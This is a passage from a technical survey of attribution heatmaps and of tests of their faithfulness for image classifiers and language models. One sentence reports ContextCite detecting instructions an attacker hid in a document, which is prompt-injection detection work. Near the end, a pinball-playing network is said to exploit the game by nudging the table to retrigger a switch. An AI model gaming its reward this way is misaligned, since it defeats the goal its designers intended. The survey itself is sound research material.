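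Tan and colleagues then drew heatmaps with AttnLRP, marking words that favoured the wrong token in red and words that favoured the foil in blue. For most of the analysed failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, they judged that the heatmap alone revealed the problem. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. In one case, a user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" should have had a negative score, but it had none in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its score was clearly negative.

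An appendix to the paper describes the AttnLRP map of this mistake differently, with high importance on "not allowed" and "commas". If both descriptions are right, these words pushed the small model towards the comma instead of having little effect.

Putting too much weight on an irrelevant word was also common, particularly in programming. One task was to list the even digits between two numbers given in either order. The program should have continued with "range(min", but the model wrote "range(a", which fails if the first number is larger. The heatmap was bright on "(a" in the function's opening line, so the model probably copied it from there.

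Sometimes the heatmap showed the evidence for competing outputs but not why the model chose one over the other. A prompt told the model to repeat a request and then answer with names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model kept copying the prompt and wrote "First". In the heatmap, "First" was strongly red, while "brackets" and the bracket symbols were strongly blue. Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the layers and found the brackets were ahead at layer 16 before "First" overtook them. The trace shows where the ranking changed but not why the later layers favoured copying.

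Results were worst for mathematics, and many failures stayed unexplained even with such tracing. In one failure, the model correctly began $1.0175^{20}$ as 1.4 but then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. A map of the prompt can show that the model used 1.0175 and 20, but not where its arithmetic went wrong. In another, most of the preference came from the marker at the start of the text. A reader would have missed this because the heatmaps show such special tokens in grey, as they often get very large scores whatever the text.

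Whether a heatmap "reveals" a failure is partly a matter of opinion. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on this in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Afterwards they agreed in 88% of EvalPlus cases.

A masking test is less subjective. In 60 failures, hiding an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token, compared with 3.7 when plain gradients ranked the tokens. The maps found words that influenced the model's choice, although avoiding one wrong token doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

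Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, and successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Think. As the models improved, the instructions' scores became more negative, meaning the instructions counted more against the mistake. This is partly because contributions roughly add up to the logit difference, which also fell. How the scores are divided among instructions, task and earlier output is therefore more informative than their total.

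The annotators labelled only failures, so it is unclear how often maps of correct answers would show the same patterns. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It studies models that write by filling in masked positions over several passes. On questions that require following a chain of facts, contrastive scores picked out the right facts just as well when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

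### Which sentences led to an answer

People who give a model a long document usually want to know which sentences it used. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, fits a surrogate to random removals of sentences. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. The surrogate is

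$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

and the weights $w_i$ are the scores. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$, which sets most weights to exactly zero.

The penalty reduces the number of model runs the method needs. For a document with 98 sentences, ordinary regression has 99 unknowns and would need at least 99 runs. ContextCite used 32 for a document of this length about the weather in Antarctica, because only two sentences mattered. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

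One can also explain a single statement from its probability given the answer so far. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and removing one sentence at a time at finding influential sentences on three datasets. According to *TracLLM* (2025), ContextCite is a version of LIME that weights all samples equally, and it does less well on very long contexts.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that caused a model to make a statement from sentences that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence causes the error but doesn't support it, so an ordinary citation wouldn't point to it. Identifying causes also helps with security. When an attacker had hidden instructions to the model in a document, their method, ContextCite, ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

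The same distinction creates a problem for checking facts. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a supporting sentence can score near zero, just as an irrelevant one would, because the model knows the fact from training. They compared how four methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after training models on documents about cybersecurity. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement for a Llama 3 model was only 0.36 to 0.43.

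Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful. That seems too harsh, since a model that has learned a fact may really depend less on the passage that contains it. But anyone who uses these scores as citations could discard the sentence needed to verify the answer.

### Learning the scores

Every method so far computes scores by a fixed formula or fits them to a sample of removals. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the scores by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. It mainly scores a model's internal parts, such as attention heads, over a set of similar examples.

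Each example has a partner with a different correct answer. A mask value $\alpha_i$ of 1 lets part $i$ work normally, and a value of 0 replaces its output with the output it gives for the partner. At each training step, the program draws a random budget $k$ and sets

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i + c_k)}}, \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

It then adjusts the scores $s_i$ so that the masked model keeps its original answer. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The masks keep the same order at every budget, so the best small set is always contained in the best larger one, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

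After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a form of integrated gradients, and further training improves them. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply, because only the order of the scores matters and they don't have to sum to a particular value.

The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding important parts of language models, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark gives the complete model a value of 1, and values above 1 come from selections that favour the original answer more strongly than the complete model does. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the method recovered more of the models' behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a measure that counts only whether the answer stays the same, on which their method also does well.

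### A model trained to be explained

Another approach is to train the model to be interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Its training differs from the usual method in three ways.

- The model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens, so a masked word is a normal input and can serve as the baseline for a heatmap.
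- An annotation program labels the training text with over 33,000 concepts, and the model learns to predict them.
- Just before the output layer, the model's vector becomes a sum of parts for these concepts and a remainder. If $h = h_1 + \dots + h_m$ and $W_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$, the logit $h \cdot W_y$ is exactly the sum of the terms $h_i \cdot W_y$.

The exact sum covers only the last step, as in a class activation map. It shows how much a concept added to a word's logit, but not how the prompt activated the concept or whether the concept's label is accurate. Strengthening or weakening a concept can change the output, which at least allows direct tests.

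The extra module takes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the performance loss seems modest. The recipe does not help with existing models.

### One picture, many maps

A model that describes a picture can have a separate heatmap for every word it writes. The picture enters as a grid of tokens alongside the text. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) describes a simple way to draw the maps. It takes the vector $z_i$ of each image token at some layer and computes the logit that the word would get if that vector went straight to the output layer:

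$$R_i = W_{\text{word}} \cdot z_i$$

This score measures how closely a patch's vector matches the word, not whether the model used the patch. If a picture contains two dogs and the model describes only one, the heatmap may highlight both dogs.

Earlier words can also interfere with the maps of later words by leaving redundant activations in them, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*. Their method takes these interactions into account. A generated word may not come from the picture at all. After "a knife and", a model might write "fork" only because the words often appear together. The method in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) looks for small image regions that are sufficient and necessary for a word, and estimates how much the word depends on the image and how much on such language patterns.

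*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) shows scores for one generated word over video frames, a sound wave, the prompt and the earlier output. Each type of input has its own colour scale, so comparing colours across types can mislead, and readers need the separate totals to make that comparison.

### Using relevance to reduce hallucination

Models that describe pictures sometimes mention things that aren't there. Allouche and Keshet (2026) found in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* that such errors often occur when the image tokens receive little relevance, and they tried to correct this during text generation. Their method is called LIME but is unrelated to the surrogate method of the same name.

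For each new token, the program computes AttnLRP scores for the image and the text. It then slightly changes the keys and values inside the attention layers to raise the image tokens' relevance, with a penalty if the next-word probabilities move too far from the original ones. The program discards these changes after the model generates the token.

The accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5 on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. When it wrote captions, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of objects in the picture that it mentioned also fell slightly, from 75.2% to 72.0%.

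In 100 examples, the image's share of the relevance rose from 10% to 17%. That alone proves little, because the program was optimising for it. A more interesting result is that the share of the image's relevance that fell on the object in question rose from 27% to 35%, although the program had no information about where the object was.

The better answers show that relevance can be used to steer what a model generates. They are weaker evidence that low image relevance causes hallucination, since the best earlier method reached 87.0% on the same questions without measuring relevance. The new method also slows generation, because every token requires several rounds of optimisation.

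## Testing whether a heatmap reports what the model used

Suppose that every ship photograph in a training set comes from one agency, which prints its watermark in the lower left corner. A network trained on these photographs learns to identify ships by the watermark alone. A faithful heatmap for "ship" would highlight that corner and look broken. Someone judging heatmaps by eye would instead choose one that highlights the hull, even though the network didn't use the hull to make its prediction.

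Samek and colleagues warn that a heatmap represents what the classifier relied on and need not match human intuition or cover the object. In their example of a handwritten 3, a tidy map that evenly covers the whole digit doesn't explain why the network chose 3 over 8 or 9. To do that, the map would have to mark the gaps on the left, where an 8 has ink.

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test maps indirectly.

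### Deletion curves

Samek and colleagues check whether the regions with the highest scores are the ones the prediction depends on. Their test has three steps.

1. Rank the regions of an image by their heatmap scores.
2. Replace the top region with random pixel values, run the network again and record the target score.
3. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and continue down the ranking.

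If the map is good, the score falls quickly. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after $k$ replacements. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall, which one then averages over many images:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big)$$

For example, if one map's ranking lowers the score from 10 to 6, then 4, then 3, the falls are 0, 4, 6 and 7, and the AOPC is 4.25. If another map's ranking lowers it from 10 to 9, then 7, then 3, the AOPC is 2.75, although both scores end at 3.

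Samek and colleagues used regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the first 100, or 15.7% of each image. They tested 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. On all three, LRP had the largest area, deconvolution the second largest and the gradient the smallest. On SUN397, the gradient's ranking was worse than a random one. The network had not trained on SUN397, and Samek and colleagues suspect that its gradients are unreliable on images so different from its training data. On both scene collections the methods beat random rankings by less than on ImageNet, probably because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere.

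The team included the inventors of LRP, but they kept the settings from their earlier paper instead of tuning them for the test. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the gradient, because the test makes large changes and a gradient describes tiny ones. The result shows that LRP is better at finding regions whose destruction hurts the prediction, which is what most people want from a heatmap.

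The test gives the correct result for the ship image. Replacing the corner with random pixels destroys the watermark and the score drops sharply, while replacing the hull barely changes the score.

It can also rate a correct map poorly. If a complaint filter responds to either "awful" or "dreadful", deleting the first word doesn't change the filter's score, so the curve starts flat even for a map that ranks both words at the top. The area also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues followed one small network through training, the area grew as the network became more accurate, so areas from different networks are not comparable. And since the altered images are unlike the training data, the network's score may fall for reasons other than lost evidence.

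### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how serious that last problem is. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mostly because it hadn't been trained on such pictures.

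Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks. For each heatmap method, they computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels. They then trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. The more accuracy falls, the better the method identified the informative pixels.

They first tried this on artificial data with sixteen numbers per example, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the informative numbers last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until all twelve uninformative numbers had been removed.

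On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, deleting the pixels chosen by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than deleting pixels at random. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Deleting the pixels chosen by two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, lowered accuracy far more than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

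Part of this result comes from the treatment of signs. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, without any averaging, made the methods perform slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only if some scores are negative, so the original rankings must have put pixels with large negative scores at the bottom, even though the network responds strongly to them.

A more basic objection is that ROAR evaluates a map of one network by training another. Suppose we delete the watermark from all the ship photographs. The new network can learn to recognise hulls, or even the grey patch in the corner, so its accuracy stays high. A map that faithfully highlighted the watermark then scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of information is removed. They recommend testing several levels of deletion and looking for a sudden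 drop. This can show that the data contain redundant sources, but not which of them the original network used.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. One possible reason is that neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. A network can fill in scattered gaps from the pixels around them, but a blurry map deletes whole areas, which are harder to fill in. ROAR is a reasonable way to find which parts of a dataset's images carry information about the labels, but a weaker test of whether a map shows what a particular network used.

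### Removing and keeping words

For text, researchers often use a pair of measures that Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label and $T$ the set of highest-scoring words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T \text{ alone})$$

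A good map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top words greatly weakens the prediction, and sufficiency close to zero, because those words alone preserve it.

The word detectors show why we need both measures. Suppose both words are present, a map correctly gives them equal scores, and a coin toss decides which of them $T$ contains.

| | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
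|---|---|---|
| "either" | 0 | 0 |
| "both" | 1 | 1 |

The same correct map fails one measure for each detector, so a bad result can reflect how the model combines words rather than a fault in the map.

These measures also use only the top of the ranking. In 2023, Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras proposed soft versions that use all the scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how close the output stays to the original. Soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability and measures how much the output changes. Zhao and Boxuan Shan applied both measures to generative language models in 2024.

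*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that this procedure favors methods whose scores are high on average, even if they rank the words badly. Higher scores keep more words in the sufficiency test, so the model's output stays closer to the original, and remove more words in the comprehensiveness test, so the output changes more. On film reviews with a Llama 3.1 model, random scores beat both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on soft sufficiency, so the test isn't measuring faithfulness. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, compared with 18 words and 0.089 for integrated gradients and 20 words and 0.087 for DeepLIFT.

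Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises all $m$ scores of a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one map scores four words 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first keeps 1.56 words on average and the second keeps 2.4. For a target of $\pi = 0.6$, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ turns the first map into the second, which already meets the target, so both maps get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

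With the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models Huang and Chan tested. But random scores still beat two or three of the eight real methods on comprehensiveness, depending on the model. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness, while no method dominated on sufficiency.

On short film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores in the sufficiency test only when at least about half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the maps put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the few words that stand out most in a heatmap may not be enough to explain a prediction.

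The corrected test still sets the embeddings of removed words to zero, which never happens in most models' training. Steerling-8B would suit such tests better because Madsen and colleagues trained it with masked words.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the model instead of the input. The argument behind their main test is short:

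1. A network stores what it learned in its weights.
2. Random weights contain none of what it learned.
3. If a method draws the same map for the trained network and for one with random weights, the map doesn't depend on what the network learned.
4. Such a map therefore can't explain what the network learned or help anyone to debug it.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests heatmap methods on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. One test replaces a network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output backwards, until nothing learned remains, and compares each new map with the original. Another trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained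 on the correct labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed practically the same even when all the weights were random.

The signs of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the rank correlation with the original signed scores fell to zero. But the bright areas stayed in place, and a person could still make out the photographed bird. Both methods give a score of zero to pixels that match the baseline, so a white digit on a black background, for example, stands out whatever the weights are. Someone who looked only at brightness could mistake a randomized network's map for a real explanation.

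Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two look very similar. Edges often lie on the object, so people readily accept a map that highlights them as showing the reason for a prediction.

Failing this test is much more informative than passing it, because a method that draws new random dots every time would pass. For the ship classifier, the faithful map of the watermark and a false map of the hull might both change when the weights change.

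Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. When they scrambled the weights, guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did worse than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. When they instead covered parts of the image with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and those kinds of LRP did clearly better than the other three. They give two reasons for the conflict.

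One is that the test favours noise. A common measure of similarity between maps, SSIM, compares them patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as completely different. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage here.

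The other reason is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network intact. The network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ the scrambled upper part. If $\phi(x)$ doesn't depend on the pixels of a lake's surface, then neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after scrambling, which makes the two maps similar. Skip connections preserve even more of the network. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a network called ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

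These are good reasons not to treat a larger change as a better result. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even after every trained layer had been scrambled. Nie and colleagues had also found that its maps hardly depend on the class. The method may still do well in deletion tests because the edges of objects matter for almost any prediction. Binder and colleagues object to the scores people calculate from partly scrambled networks, but they don't dispute that a good map should depend on the weights.

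### Shifting every input

The constant-shift test changes the numbers that encode an image but keeps the network's behaviour the same. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network for handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 and built a copy for values between −1 and 0. If the shift is $m$ and a unit in the first layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the copy uses the bias $b - w^{T}m$, which cancels the shift. Both networks give the same output for every digit, so they require a heatmap method to produce the same map for both.

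Shifting the input can change gradient times input even when the output stays the same. For an input of 0.5, a single unit with a weight of 2 and no bias has an output of 1, and gradient times input is also 1. If the input is shifted by −1 to −0.5 and the bias is raised to 2 to compensate, the output is still 1, but gradient times input becomes −1, so the same pixel appears to count against the prediction.

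The gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and the basic version of LRP failed. SmoothGrad passed when applied to a method that passed and failed when applied to one that failed.

Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black under both encodings. It failed when the shift was a picture of a checked box instead of a single number, because a uniform image no longer represented black. Kindermans and colleagues could also choose the shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map. This is easy for gradient times input, because the map of the copy is the gradient times $x + m$, and one can pick $m$ to produce almost any picture wherever the gradient isn't zero.

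Integrated gradients can avoid the failure if one shifts the baseline along with the data. The test is a stronger objection to gradient times input, which always uses zero as its baseline, regardless of what an input of zero depicts.

Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails the randomisation test. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline fails this test, although its signed scores change when the model's weights are randomised. Each test checks one necessary property, so passing one is little evidence that a method will pass the others.

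### Tasks with known answers

Researchers who design the task themselves know which part of the input should matter. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One model learns to name the digit and another the shape. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. Both methods therefore passed this version of the randomisation test, so the result of such a test depends partly on the task.

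This doesn't necessarily contradict Nie and colleagues. A network trained only to recognise digits is unlikely to develop filters for shapes, so a method that shows whatever activates the filters will highlight the digit. The resulting heatmap is useful for finding the object a network responds to, but it doesn't explain why the network predicted 3 rather than 8.

For sequences, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* shows that a method can pass a test on one task and fail on a similar one. The paper tests contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's internal state into a part due to one word and a part due to everything else. The method's scores correlated almost perfectly with both numbers when the network had to add them, but when it had to subtract one from the other, the correlation with the first number was −0.26, where it should have been 1.

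The network also may not use the rule behind the labels. The ship photographs were labelled by whether they showed a ship, but the network relied on watermarks. A synthetic dataset can contain such a cue without anyone noticing. Experiments that prevent the network from using part of the image, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did, give firmer answers, but only about that part. Larger synthetic benchmarks include CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, which allows tests of individual parts of artificial birds. Even a method that passes all these tests may fail on photographs, where the evidence is messier and the networks are larger.

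### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues released a comparison of 13 heatmap methods applied to eight image classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer designs. All the tests used the same 1,000 real photographs, which have hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

They measured localisation first with the pointing game, which checks whether the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. They then compared how the methods ranked on different networks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two networks ranked the methods identically, and one of about 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation than standard attention.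 A method that does well on convolutional networks may therefore do badly on a transformer.

The pointing game is also very easy because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. A random pixel usually counts as a hit, and a map that is always brightest near the centre does very well. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92. For six of the methods, Nishankar and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the map's total score falls inside the object's exact outline.

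| Network | Grad-CAM: brightest pixel in box | Grad-CAM: share inside outline | VarGrad: brightest pixel in box | VarGrad: share inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

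Under the stricter measure, Grad-CAM's perfect scores on Swin-B and MaxViT-S fell to 0.51 and 0.60, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. Most of the apparent success came from the original metric reaching its maximum. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks under the stricter measure.

Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 by both measures. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the attention mechanism, which gives every cell of the last layer information from the whole image. The cells become more alike, and the brightest one may not lie on the object.

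Both measures score a map by how well it locates the object, so the benchmark's clearest results concern plausibility. A map of the hull would score higher on either measure than the faithful map of the watermark. The benchmark also tested faithfulness by changing 224 randomly chosen input values at a time and checking whether the output fell more when the map gave those values high scores. The results ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly ($p = 0.57$). This may be because changing 224 values, less than 1% of the image, hardly affects the prediction. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

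They also measured how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout was by far the most stable method, but its maps were nearly flat and located objects poorly. Stability alone doesn't make a map good, since a blank map would be even more stable. The comparison is also limited because the networks differ in size as well as design, and because all the tests ignored the signs of the scores, which disadvantages methods that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

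### When methods disagree

Popular explanation methods often disagree, which is a problem for anyone who responds to imperfect tests by drawing several maps and trusting what they have in common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and measured how well methods agree, for example by counting how many of the top features two explanations share. They found that practitioners often resolved disagreements with improvised rules of thumb.

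Disagreement between methods doesn't by itself show that any of them is wrong. In the small network from the discussion of LRP, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5, while its removal effect is −2. Both are correct because they measure different things. But if two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity, such as two approximations of the same Shapley values, and they disagree, at least one of them must be inaccurate.

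Agreement between heatmap methods is also weak evidence that they show what the model used. In many networks, gradient times input and the basic LRP rule are the same calculation, so their agreement adds nothing. Methods that tend to highlight large central objects could all highlight a ship's hull whether or not the model used it.

The findings of Krishna and colleagues are therefore mainly a warning about how people use heatmaps. Someone who can choose among ten maps after seeing them can support almost any explanation of a prediction, and a reader who sees only the chosen map can't tell that this happened. If one map highlights the hull and another the watermark, it is better to test the model than to go with the feature most maps highlight. One can paint over the watermark on a ship photograph, then add it to a photograph of an empty street, and check whether the "ship" score falls in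 the first case and rises in the second.

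## Finding faults in models and training data

The watermarked ships are a made-up example, but PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test collection of 9,963 photographs of twenty kinds of object, had a very similar problem. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom, and researchers compared image classifiers on the collection for years without noticing. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found the tag by using a heatmap, as described in *Analyzing Classifiers*.

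### Horses and a copyright tag

They compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep convolutional network that had first been trained on ImageNet. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, compares small patches from all over the image with 256 typical patches, summarises the differences in a long list of numbers and passes the list to a linear model. The usual score on this collection, average precision, measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. Over all twenty classes, the deep network scored 72.1% and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%. For horses they scored 81.6% and 80.5%, so nobody could tell from these scores that the two used different evidence.

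LRP heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on a copyright tag to recognize horses. For one photograph, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. The average heatmap over many horse pictures was bright in the same corner, so the pattern wasn't limited to one photograph. The tag came from an online library of horse pictures and appeared in both the training and test images, so relying on it didn't hurt the test score.

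Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, edited pictures to test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

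Boats were a less clear-cut case. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for "boat" were brightest on the water. To measure this for every class, Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance outside the box}}{\text{average relevance inside the box}}$$

The Fisher vector classifier had especially high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by water and sky. Given a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". Relying on a copyright tag is a fault in any use, but water is real evidence for a boat in most photographs, so whether relying on it is a fault depends on where someone plans to use the classifier.

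### Sorting heatmaps by computer

Someone had to look at the heatmap for the right horse picture to notice the bright corner, but nobody can look at every heatmap for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person needs to check only a few from each group.

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class and shrink each map to a small grid, for example 20 by 20 cells.
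2. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
3. Work out from the links how many separate groups there are.
4. Show examples from each group to a person, who decides whether the model's evidence is legitimate.

The third step computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where the entry $w_{ij}$ of $W$ is the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. If four maps form two linked pairs, with links of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the pairs, they become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. Real groups usually have some links between them, so analysts look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

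The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course in another, and on the copyright tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. Running the same analysis on the photographs themselves gave a single dense group, so the pictures alone would not have revealed the problem.

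It also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound on horses. That network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded their photographs by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue bands at the top and bottom. One group of "aeroplane" heatmaps was bright on these bands. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier checked heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand.

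They again tested the idea by changing the images. Padding aeroplane photographs with random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, while sky-blue padding lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the score. The network still recognised most aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplane itself, so this dependence was weaker than the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on the tag.

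SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it groups maps that are bright in the same places. That is probably why the copyright tag ended up in two groups. A sticker whose position varied from picture to picture might not form a group.

Heatmaps can expose faults in models that choose actions, as well as in classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. After long training, its heatmaps no longer marked the flippers. The researchers then watched the games and saw that the network never used the flippers and instead scored by nudging the virtual table so that the ball kept crossing the same switch. On a real table, such strong nudging would soon end the turn.

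### Chest X-rays

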